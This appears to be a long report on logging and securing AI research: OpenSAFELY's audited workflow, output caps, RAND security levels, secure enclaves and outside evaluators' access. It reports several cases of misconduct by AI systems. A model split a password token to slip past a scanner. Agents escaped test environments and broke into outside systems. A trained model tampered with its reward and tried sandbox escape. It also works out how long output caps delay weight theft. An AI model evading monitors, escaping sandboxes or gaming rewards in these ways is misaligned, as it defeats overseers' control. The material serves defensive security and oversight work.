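Exact replay matters most for long replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites evidence that longer outputs vary more between runs, which makes sense because one different token changes the context for every token after it. A simple fix is to save the reply, which takes about 4 bytes a token, and have the reviewer feed it back into the model instead of generating it again. The activations will still differ slightly, because processing existing text can involve different arithmetic from generating it. The difference would rarely matter to a reviewer who wants to know whether a feature was active or whether patching changed the answer.

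### Patient records as a working example

Medical researchers in England already work under a log much like this one. OpenSAFELY, developed by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, runs their code on the family doctors' records of more than 99% of the population, and they never see a record. A project goes through these steps:

1. The researchers apply, and NHS England decides whether to approve the project. An advisory group reviews applications, and in August 2026 NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) recorded its support for a study of a test used to diagnose bowel cancer.
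2. They write their code on their own computers and try it on dummy data, which the software generates at random with the same structure as the real records.
3. They put the code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and press a button to submit it. A server runs it on the real records, inside the data centre that already holds them.
4. OpenSAFELY records each job on a public website, including what it did, who requested it and when.
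5. The researchers look at summary tables and graphs inside the secure system, along with files that help them find errors.
6. If they want to take a result out, at least two trained people first check that it can't identify a patient. The system records the checkers' requests for changes and the researchers' replies.

Bennett Institute (2025) describes this workflow. OpenSAFELY's public log includes failures. In a copy from June 2026, a request from a University of Manchester project on identifying pregnancies failed in the afternoon, and the project's next request, a little over two hours later, succeeded. The latest request in that copy was number 26,291. Researchers can keep their code private while they work on it, but must publish it when they share their results or within 12 months of first running it on real data, whichever comes first.

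By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects that led to more than 100 published outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). One project tracked vaccination across nearly 58 million records and found gaps by ethnicity and deprivation (University of Oxford, 2026). *Time trends in newly recorded diagnoses of 19 long term conditions* (2026) found that new diagnoses of all 19 conditions fell sharply in the first year of the pandemic. The service accepted only COVID-19 research until February 2026, when it opened to other subjects (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

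The log also made the research easier to check. Nab and colleagues counted 59 papers completed by January 2024, all with published code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of papers across medical research.

So researchers can do a lot of good work under a strict log. But this is a favourable case, because many of these researchers had no other way to use the whole country's records and would have accepted heavy restrictions. Staff at an AI company who can already load the weights would mainly notice the access they had lost.

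### What the work costs researchers

People who have used OpenSAFELY complain most about debugging. NHSX (2021), a digital unit of the health service whose analysts were the first outside users, reported that their first real results contained errors that testing on dummy data hadn't caught, and that they couldn't look at the records to find the cause. OpenSAFELY's developers then wrote a tool that reports harmless summary statistics about the raw data. NHS England's *Working with a Trusted Research Environment* describes similar trouble for a later team, whose code ran on dummy data but failed on the server because the real data had a different format.

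That team also spent a lot of time getting started. They needed accreditation, which could take weeks, and software that the health service's laptops didn't allow. They couldn't connect to the server that held their results, so OpenSAFELY's staff had to view and check the results for them. OpenSAFELY advised researchers to spend 50% to 60% of their working time on the project during the first four weeks. The team still judged the platform worth using again.

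New users also need staff time. The Bennett Institute pairs each one with an experienced researcher, and its *Co-pilots give newcomers a helping hand* (2025) describes this support as very intensive at first. NHS England now also charges £25,000, which the Bennett Institute's announcement describes as the price of a project and OpenSAFELY (2026) describes as an annual licence fee.

The best figures are for checking results before release. *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) reports that researchers submitted 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. The checkers replied to 49% within two days and 91% within seven. They also timed their reviews for 75 requests, and about 55% of these reviews took less than 10 minutes and 95% took less than 30. At 40 requests a month, with two checkers each spending half an hour on every request, the work would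 take about 40 hours a month.

This is manageable only because people check what leaves the system and don't read most of the log. The first 50 outside projects made more than 10,000 job requests. If two people had each spent 10 minutes on every request, the review would have taken over 3,300 hours, about two years of one person's work. OpenSAFELY also asks researchers to request few releases, typically of final results for publication, because each one involves substantial review (OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs*). An interpretability researcher who wants to look at a new plot every few minutes couldn't work that way.

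Researchers may also worry that a log exposes their ideas before they publish, though arguments about logging don't quantify this. Nab and colleagues mention concerns about intellectual property as a barrier to open research, but didn't measure them. The worry would be stronger at an AI company, where a colleague, or a rival who stole the log, could read every step of an unpublished method.

Researchers may also become more cautious if they know that someone could read every request. A person building a model organism with a planted loyalty has to write training data that would look terrible out of context, and might choose a less interesting project instead. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for research on models. A company could roughly estimate the effect by comparing the kinds of experiment a team runs before and after logging begins.

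| Cost | Evidence | Does logging itself cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on each run | Measured on NDIF | No, it comes from the network |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Measured, at 1.04 to 10.3 times the usual time per token | Only if the log relies on exact replay |
| Waiting for checkers, and the checkers' time | Measured at OpenSAFELY | No, it comes from limits on what may leave |
| Harder debugging | Users' accounts | No, it comes from hiding the data |
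| Set-up and training | Users' accounts | Partly |
| Exposure of unpublished ideas | Asserted | Yes |
| Caution about being watched | Asserted | Yes |

The burdens that people have measured come mostly from keeping researchers at a distance from the data or the model. Nobody has measured the burden of keeping the record itself. A company could therefore log its own staff without imposing most of the burdens that OpenSAFELY's users describe. Its researchers could still see every activation and pause a run halfway through, as long as a server saved each command. Building that server would be a real expense, and Nab and colleagues' experience suggests that the company would also have to help people learn to use it.

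### Where the comparison breaks down

OpenSAFELY's checkers have a fairly clear job, which is to look for anything that could identify a patient, such as an unrounded count. They can usually fix what they find. Nobody has an equally clear rule for what a table of activations reveals about a model. OpenSAFELY has a similar problem with risk prediction models, and its *Policies for researchers* lets checkers refuse to release a file containing one if it is too large for them to assess. An adapter with millions of weights would be too large by that standard, and adapters are among the most common products of alignment research.

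The research also creates new things to protect. A study of blood pressure leaves the patients' records unchanged, but a fine-tuning experiment creates a new model that someone could use to cause harm. Checking a results table doesn't prevent that harm if the model stays on the server and people can still query it.

OpenSAFELY's designers consider it an advantage that researchers can't explore the data freely, because people who try many analyses on one dataset tend to find patterns that aren't there. They want researchers to choose a hypothesis first. Interpretability researchers often don't have one until they have looked, and logging their work needn't require them to choose one earlier.

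People trust OpenSAFELY largely because the public can read its log. An AI company can't publish the code its researchers run without giving away secrets and perhaps instructions for misuse. So anyone who reads its log would have to do so in private, which raises the separate question of who should hold the log.

OpenSAFELY's public log includes every line of code its users run on the real data, because they can run it only through the platform. The companies that store the data prepare the database before researchers reach it, and their staff presumably work outside the log. An AI company that logged visiting researchers but not its own engineers would have the same gap, and it would matter more because the engineers can change the model.

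Models are easier to log than patient records in one respect, because a finished model's weights don't change unless someone changes them. The supplier rebuilds OpenSAFELY's main database every week as patients move and doctors correct their notes, so nobody can rerun last year's analysis on exactly last year's data.

### Why did she run it?

A log doesn't record why someone ran an experiment. The entries for training a model organism with a planted loyalty could contain the same code and nearly the same training data as the entries for training a model with a real secret loyalty.

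The approval field helps somewhat, because it records a stated purpose and the name of a colleague who accepted it. But researchers write the purpose themselves, and a conspirator would write something respectable and might even use a real model organism project as cover. OpenSAFELY's staff can't know a researcher's intent either, but this matters less because a checker can stop a table that identifies a patient whether or not the researcher meant harm. A checker can't simply delete a disloyal model, because auditors need it to exist.

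The reviewer can learn more from what happens to the model afterwards. Someone building a model organism would normally give it to auditors and write up the findings, whereas a conspirator has to get the model, or its adapter, into something people use. If the log records every copy and merge, a reviewer can trace the altered weights from the training run to wherever they ended up and ask the people involved to explain.

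She can also work backwards from the model customers are using. If its hash matches a version in the log, she can trace how the company made it. If it matches nothing, someone has changed the model in a way the log doesn't cover.

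## Does an interface stop the weights from being copied?

The easiest way to change a model without leaving a log entry is to change a copy kept elsewhere. Once a raw copy exists, the log remains accurate about work done on the server, but it can no longer be a complete record of work on that model. Weights shared for research have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

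A logged interface never gives anyone the file containing the weights. But everything it returns depends on the weights, so someone who collected enough output might be able to work out some of them. How well the interface protects the weights depends on what it returns, how much, and to whom.

### Why internals leak more than text

Hurel and colleagues cite published work that recovered parts of models, including a commercial one, from the outputs of an interface. Such recovery is harder to prevent when an interface returns activations or gradients than when it returns only text.

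Part of the reason is that activations contain far more data than text. The 70-billion-weight Llama picks each token of text from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so recording one token takes 17 bits. Recording the activations for that token takes about 10 million bits, even with only one list of numbers per layer. Text also hides most of the calculation, because the model reduces all those numbers to a single token. A researcher who can read internals sees the numbers themselves and chooses which ones to look at.

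*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that a company can set a much tighter limit on outgoing data if the data is text, because text generally compresses better than weights. In the most extreme version, a very capable model would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. That might work for a chatbot, but not for a researcher who needs to plot activations.

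Theft is also easier to spot when the normal output is text. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, lists large amounts of output that people can't read as a warning sign for companies to monitor. On an interpretability service, almost all the normal traffic would be unreadable to people.

Even if an interface returns only text, a rival can train its own model to imitate the replies, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues note OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation doesn't give the rival the original weights, however.

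### What 100 megabytes a day allows

An output cap limits the total amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights. With a 10-gigabyte cap, an attacker can steal at most 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. Anthropic already limits outgoing data in this way, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

Suppose a company hosts a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, and lets a researcher take out 100 megabytes a day. Copying all the weights would take

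140,000 MB ÷ 100 MB = 1,400 days,

or almost four years. But one list of activations per layer comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token in a model like this, so the same cap lets her download the full activations for only about 76 tokens a day, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

The cap affects other kinds of result very differently:

| What she takes out | Size | How much fits into one day |
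|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer | 1.3 MB per token | 76 tokens |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB per token | About 6,100 tokens |
| A simple probe on one layer | 16 KB | About 6,100 probes |
| One score per patching run | 4 bytes | 25 million runs |
| A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 2.1 GB | A twentieth of one |

So bulk analysis has to run on the server. Downloading the activations for a million tokens would take about 36 years, but the server could train a probe on them and return 16 kilobytes. The researcher would also have to keep her autoencoder on the server and look up which texts activate each feature there.

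A cap interferes less with exploratory work than a rule that the server may return only finished scores. A plot of 1,000 activations reduced to two dimensions needs only 2,000 numbers, and the researcher could still download some raw activations to see why a probe had failed. But she couldn't get around the cap by watching the server's screen from home, because even a video link of 1 megabit a second would send 3.6 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, 36 times her allowance.

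The figure of 1,400 days overstates the protection because, as RAND points out, models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. A thief who kept only those bits would need to copy 35 gigabytes, which takes 350 days. To allow for other shortcuts, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file. On that assumption, a thief needs at most 140 days, which is less time than many research projects take.

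As an example of a safe limit, RAND suggests letting out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, with each weight counted at 4 bits. For this model, that is 350 megabytes a year, or just under 1 megabyte a day. In a day, a researcher couldn't download the full activations for even one token but could collect about 240,000 patching scores.

RAND's other example is a looser limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers. One researcher would need almost three years to take a 4-bit copy of this model, but all 50 together, or someone who had stolen all their passwords, would need about three weeks. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and a 4-bit copy of a one-terabyte model would take the 50 people about five months. The company therefore has to track the total data leaving through all accounts, which is easy if it logs every request and hard if some routes go unlogged.

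Caps restrict research less as models grow. If a designer doubles the length of the activation lists, the number of weights roughly quadruples while the activations for each token double. A cap set at a fixed percentage of the weights then lets researchers export activations for about twice as many tokens. Caps restrict research more on smaller models, and RAND warns that they may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

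Some of RAND's experts thought output caps were extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right about different users. Someone who runs finished methods would hardly notice a cap, but someone who trains autoencoders on their own cluster would have to change how they work.

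*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds a requirement that every message leaving the server match a request that came in. This barely burdens researchers, and it prevents a program secretly planted on the server from sending data out by itself.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's numbers come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. A revision in June 2024 made only minor changes.

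| Level | Whom it should keep out | Rules that affect researchers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur hackers | The company records which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, though researchers may copy them between servers. The company records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Nobody can read the weights directly |
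| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps all output at about 5% of the size of the weights per year |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

SL3 matters most for research, because it is the lowest level meant to stop insiders. RAND says that people there should use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and it offers three designs:

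- **Approved functions.** The security team checks each function that researchers can call.
- **Capped code.** Researchers run any code they like on a server with a strict output cap.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers run any code and see any result, on computers with no connection to the outside.

RAND also says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that bypasses the limits or monitoring. That is close to requiring complete logging, although RAND's aim is to prevent theft, and its levels are a guide that companies can adapt.

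Blocking direct reads of the weights would hinder research less than it might seem, because researchers can use probes, patching and steering without seeing the weights. It would most affect those who study the weight matrices themselves, though they could run much of their analysis on the server. But a company would have to replace a lot of software. RAND observes that popular debugging and interpretability tools fit none of the three designs, because they give the user full access to the weights.

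Approved functions are more restrictive. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one function that runs the model and returns the results from its last layer, and another that takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the input. A researcher could train a model this way, but she couldn't read or patch anything in the middle layers, where most interpretability work happens. Adding functions for that work means checking what each could reveal through repeated use, since a function can leak weights without copying them outright. RAND counts custom loss functions, which alignment researchers use a lot, among the risky cases.

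### Isolating code and signing it

Capped code has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach the network, other users' work or the rest of the machine. Researchers therefore can't download a library or dataset halfway through an experiment.

Stricter security also limits which programs can run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft rules for companies that want to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. In its main example, a company close to automating its own AI research would keep the weights of its most capable models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each in a single building. Interpretability and fine-tuning would happen inside the enclaves, using only code that had passed tests and been digitally signed. The connections out would be physically too slow to carry off the weights. Researchers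 could work from other offices over a wider network with no internet connection.

That would slow down work on new ideas. An interpretability researcher may rewrite her code dozens of times in an afternoon, and the draft makes no exception for small changes. RAND's rules would cause similar delays. At SL3, at least two people have to approve changes to sensitive code, and at SL4, any change to the interface's code has to wait at least 24 hours. These delays are tolerable for researchers using a stable set of tools, but not for those developing new ones.

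A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine, including the people who run it. It can also prove which program it is running. The draft's Weight Enclaves are whole groups of machines, although they are meant to use chips that have secure enclaves. Under RAND's SL4, the key that unlocks the weights stays inside the secure enclave, which runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Read literally, this rules out returning any of the model's internals. A company could approve programs that return probe scores, but auditors would have to examine each one. The proof of which program ran would make a very reliable entry in a research log.

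The technology isn't ready for much of this. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported secure enclaves but didn't consider them ready for everyday use on graphics processors. Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips still fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a separate chip for part of their protection, and manufacturers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Charnock and colleagues write that the tools need to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves shared between organisations still require all parties to be online at the same time.

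Thiergart and colleagues also point out that existing systems can't stop someone from combining individually allowed operations into one that leaks the weights. This is a particular problem for a research service like NDIF, where users build experiments out of PyTorch's 217 basic operations. A company could check and sign all of these operations and still know very little about what a researcher might build with them. The draft suggests approving larger bundles of operations that reviewers have checked as a whole. Reviewers could approve activation patching this way, but not a method that nobody has invented yet.

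### Rooms and people

In an isolated room, researchers can do most of what the other defences prevent. They can plot whatever they like, pause a run halfway and look at as many activations as they want, because the data stays in the building. RAND's version has no network connection, disables USB ports and Bluetooth, and uses guards or other security to keep storage devices from going in or out. This protection depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper.

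Someone has to travel to the room, and RAND says this approach costs more and is harder to expand than the others. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a staff member to coordinate the visit. They warn that companies may lack people with the experience or time to set this up.

The company would also have to build logging into the machines, since being in the room doesn't create a record of what researchers do there.

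A room also protects weights much better than it protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways a company might lose the methods and know-how behind AI progress, which someone can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. An output cap would not help, since a detail such as the number of layers in a model is a few digits long. This is a reason to withhold a model's architecture even from trusted evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR.

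Vetting is the main defence against people who memorise information, and it also helps to protect weights. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all staff and rescreening every six months for those with access to the weights. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The SL5 draft has five levels of clearance, and only people at the highest could enter the most protected areas without an escort. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help.

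Vetting delays researchers and reduces how many can take part. A doctoral student with a three-month project might not get through the checks in time. Under RAND's SL3, there are also limits on numbers, and at most 100 people could run arbitrary code under an output cap, 50 could use an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens, while others saw no need for such a drastic reduction. RAND responds that better interfaces reduce the conflict between security and access, because many people can use a model without being able to read its weights.

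### RUSI's framework for outside evaluators

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. Google supported the project. The framework covers outside evaluators of closed models, not company staff, and rates how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. These are the ratings most relevant to research:

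| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Harmful changes to the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading replies | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues' "high" rating for theft applies to a category that includes both reading activations and reading weights, and the main danger they list there is someone taking the weights directly. An interface that returned a few activations and never the weights should be safer, but the framework doesn't rate it separately. They call their ratings indicative and want data from evaluations to refine them.

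Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting against theft with secure enclaves, environments from which users can't export data, access limited to the task, personnel screening, and logging and review of sessions. Companies should make login credentials expire automatically, because a forgotten account lets someone keep collecting output long after an evaluation ends. These controls are compatible with deep access, and Hurel and colleagues argue that security should make evaluation possible instead of being a reason to refuse it. They found no international standard for granting such access, so each company still decides for itself.

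The rating for harmful changes shows that controls designed to keep data in can't be relied on to stop someone from altering a model. The rank-one edit discussed earlier takes up about 74 kilobytes, so more than 1,300 edits of that size would fit under a cap of 100 megabytes a day. An insider who wants to plant a secret loyalty doesn't need to take anything out, because she can alter a model on the company's own machines and wait for her colleagues to release it. Even a company that blocked every attempt to steal its weights would need a log to discover such a change.

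### Copies that already exist

An interface protects only the copies behind it. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects companies to cut back on this, and RAND's SL2 already forbids it. But even at SL2, RAND accepts that a company's internal servers may hold untracked copies, because researchers put them there for their work.

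At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre, and the company records it. But a thief may not need a full copy, because many large models use only some of their weights for any given token. RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model could give someone dangerous capabilities.

A company that wants a complete log therefore has to start by finding every copy of the model on its own systems, including backups, old snapshots and versions converted to 4 bits. It then needs to delete each copy or put it behind the interface. If it misses a copy on an old research server, whoever finds that copy can use the model without being logged.

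## What do AI companies allow and record today?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of ambitious security projects it might try. One was to test a system in which everyone at the company, including researchers and the people who train models, would work through APIs without handling raw weights. With good records, that would be a logged interface for staff. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of targets it has met, changed or dropped, the company had started two projects by April, neither of them the API trial. It could be running something similar without announcing it, since it leaves some details out of the public version of its plans to avoid helping attackers.

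### Anthropic's plan to watch its own work

Anthropic's current targets are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last revised on October 19, 2026. The one closest to a research log is called "eyes on everything" and is due on January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Its reasons include theft, sabotage and the possibility that an insider, an attacker or a model has manipulated training. The wording is the same as in the May version.

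As publicly described, this goal falls short of complete logging. It covers "critical" activities, a term that has no public definition. A full training run surely counts, but a weight edit that takes two seconds on one processor might not. The goal is also to move "toward" such a state, so Anthropic could reasonably claim success in January with some research still unrecorded. And a central record might show that a job ran, who started it and on which machines, but omit the code and data a reviewer would need to work out what it did.

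The same roadmap shows how Anthropic's other targets have fared. The judgements in the last column are the company's own.

| Goal | Target date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central records of critical development work | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Many security improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open, with data-centre and platform security added |
| Automatic investigation of attacks that misuse its products | January 1, 2027 | Open |
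| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Prototypes from those two projects | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" met, after Anthropic postponed part of one from May |
| Find ways round its safeguards as well as paid outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Met early |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Met, with no follow-up goal |
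| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants its models to behave. As part of the retired goal, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses after pretraining. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent re-run also found nothing. These results are a sensible reason to drop a check for accidents, but they are less reassuring about a deliberate attempt to plant a secret loyalty. A representative sample can easily miss a small set of examples, and Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples to reverse the misalignment they had trained into GPT-4o.

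The report on customers' data shows that even the customer log has gaps. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects sensitive information, but the company says it would greatly hamper misuse detection if everyone had it. Anthropic set no new public goal after finishing the report, but it says a major project is under way to improve what it retains for certain future models.

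### A secure laboratory in miniature

One of the two projects that Anthropic did start is a mock secure research environment, a small-scale simulation of the company's main work under extreme security. The plan included isolated networks, a few limited remote connections that Anthropic calls "green lines", and matching physical controls. Anthropic wanted partly to find out how much productivity would suffer. Unlike OpenSAFELY, the trial could therefore provide evidence on how tight restrictions affect people who are used to working without them.

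In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage from May 15 to September 30 so that the people working on it could work on general security. It also wrote that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive. The draft standard for RAND's highest security level aims at 2028 or 2029, so Anthropic's doubts don't directly contradict it, but they suggest that the standard could come too late for the models it is meant to protect.

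By October the company had made more progress than that note implied. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, and looked at the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections. It had started putting controls from the project into production. It planned to move some inference (running finished models) into isolated environments soon, but most of the physical security would come later.

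Inference is a natural place to start because, unlike interpretability research, it runs the same program all day, so security staff can check it once. Anthropic's update doesn't include a figure for lost productivity, which another company would most want to know before asking its researchers to work this way.

### Signing what models write

The other project tries to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic worries that a sophisticated attacker could alter a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve the attacker's goals. If staff could check which weights produced each output, they would notice the change.

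Anthropic's "inference verification" project has a prototype running on the company's live service. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. A digital signature is a short code calculated from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the message hasn't changed. Checking the signatures has already revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault. A signature can show which server sent a reply, but it doesn't by itself show which weights the server used, so the prototype presumably does something more, perhaps similar to the activation fingerprints in DiFR. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it because it thinks there are several ways to get the same assurance.

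This would make one field of a research log, the model version, much more trustworthy, because a reviewer could tie each reply to an exact version. It wouldn't show whether someone had read activations or trained an adapter. It also can't detect a secret loyalty that an insider planted during training, because the compromised weights would be the official ones and would pass every check. Only records of the training itself would help with that.

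### What Anthropic monitors already

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by a third party. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes what the company changed.

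Anthropic reviews the work of its internal coding agents after the fact, which it calls offline monitoring, and has now extended this to most other ways staff use its most capable models as agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In new safeguards for evaluations, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious) blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

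Anthropic also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and the company collects more information about what happens on each machine. These changes should make it harder to copy a model without a record and to take the copy away, but it is difficult to judge how much harder without knowing how many accounts still have standing access.

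Most of the monitoring Anthropic describes is of AI agents. If a researcher asks an agent to fine-tune a model, the request leaves a transcript, but if she writes the training script herself, the only record may be what machine-level monitoring picks up. This gap should shrink as researchers have agents write more of their code, but a person planning something illicit would have a reason to write the code herself, and controls designed to prevent accidents won't stop her.

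Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also avoids training on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because doing so could teach the model to hide its reasoning. It found that a fraction of its training runs had done this by accident because of several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models train on) for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. People had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

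So a company with strong reasons to know what went into its own models can still miss things that its systems recorded. This is a good argument for keeping central records, but someone also has to act on them.

The records have also helped alignment research. Anthropic's researchers took 80 real training environments that its monitoring or quality checks had found to be open to cheating, and trained a large model on them without the usual protections. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. This model organism would have been harder to build without a record of which environments were faulty.

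### OpenAI's records

Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. OpenAI has pointed out that a model working for days can spread its intentions over many steps that each look harmless, and people can do the same. In OpenAI's example, a model noticed that other systems had successful private solutions to its problem and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password, so the model split the token in two and disguised the pieces. OpenAI concludes that monitors have to follow the whole sequence of actions.

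A reviewer reading a research log has the same difficulty. Someone might prepare data on Monday, train an adapter on Wednesday and merge it into another model a week later. Each entry could pass an automatic check, and the reviewer would have reason for concern only after connecting them.

OpenAI appears to keep extensive records of how its models train and behave. It has agreed to show outside assessors material that includes training snapshots, training data, records of interventions during training, monitoring systems and behaviours that monitors flagged. This material describes the models but does not show whether OpenAI records each time a researcher reads activations or edits weights.

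Testers who attacked these monitoring systems have found vulnerabilities in them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also found a number of new ones. METR argues that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Agents now do some research themselves, so any record of that research is less reliable if they can edit their own logs.

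### What counts as enough access for outsiders?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They propose three preliminary access levels that they think match the code's different standards.

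| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

The AL scale improves on the word "appropriate", because an evaluator who asks for AL3 and gets AL1 can describe the difference in terms everyone understands. The scale measures only the depth of access, and the time an evaluator gets is a separate question. AL3, like "white-box", therefore doesn't distinguish working through a server from holding a copy of the weights.

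Real arrangements also mix the levels. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. METR (2026) says it received the finished model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It lists no activations or gradients, so access to the model was close to black-box, but METR learned more about the model than AL1 implies. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

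Some outsiders have studied a company's experiments without running their own. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially to estimate the worst-case harm they could do. This took a lot of computing, so OpenAI invited assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Over several weeks, they read transcripts of the evaluations and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. A good research log would make such reviews much stronger, because reviewers could see experiments the company had not chosen to tell them about.

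Evaluators don't always want their work logged. OpenAI has given some testers zero data retention where they needed it, meaning it doesn't keep their requests. Testers have good reason to want this, since a company that stored their test questions could train its next model on them. A complete logging system would have to address this, for instance by having someone other than the developer keep the records.

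Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late, however deep the testers' access. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, well before any release. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an API to the model can't reveal.

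### METR inside Anthropic

The six METR employees who moved into Anthropic in October 2026 have the deepest access of any outsiders described here. They can't access the model's architecture, customer data or legally privileged information, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted information.

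Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It also encourages staff to talk to the six evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

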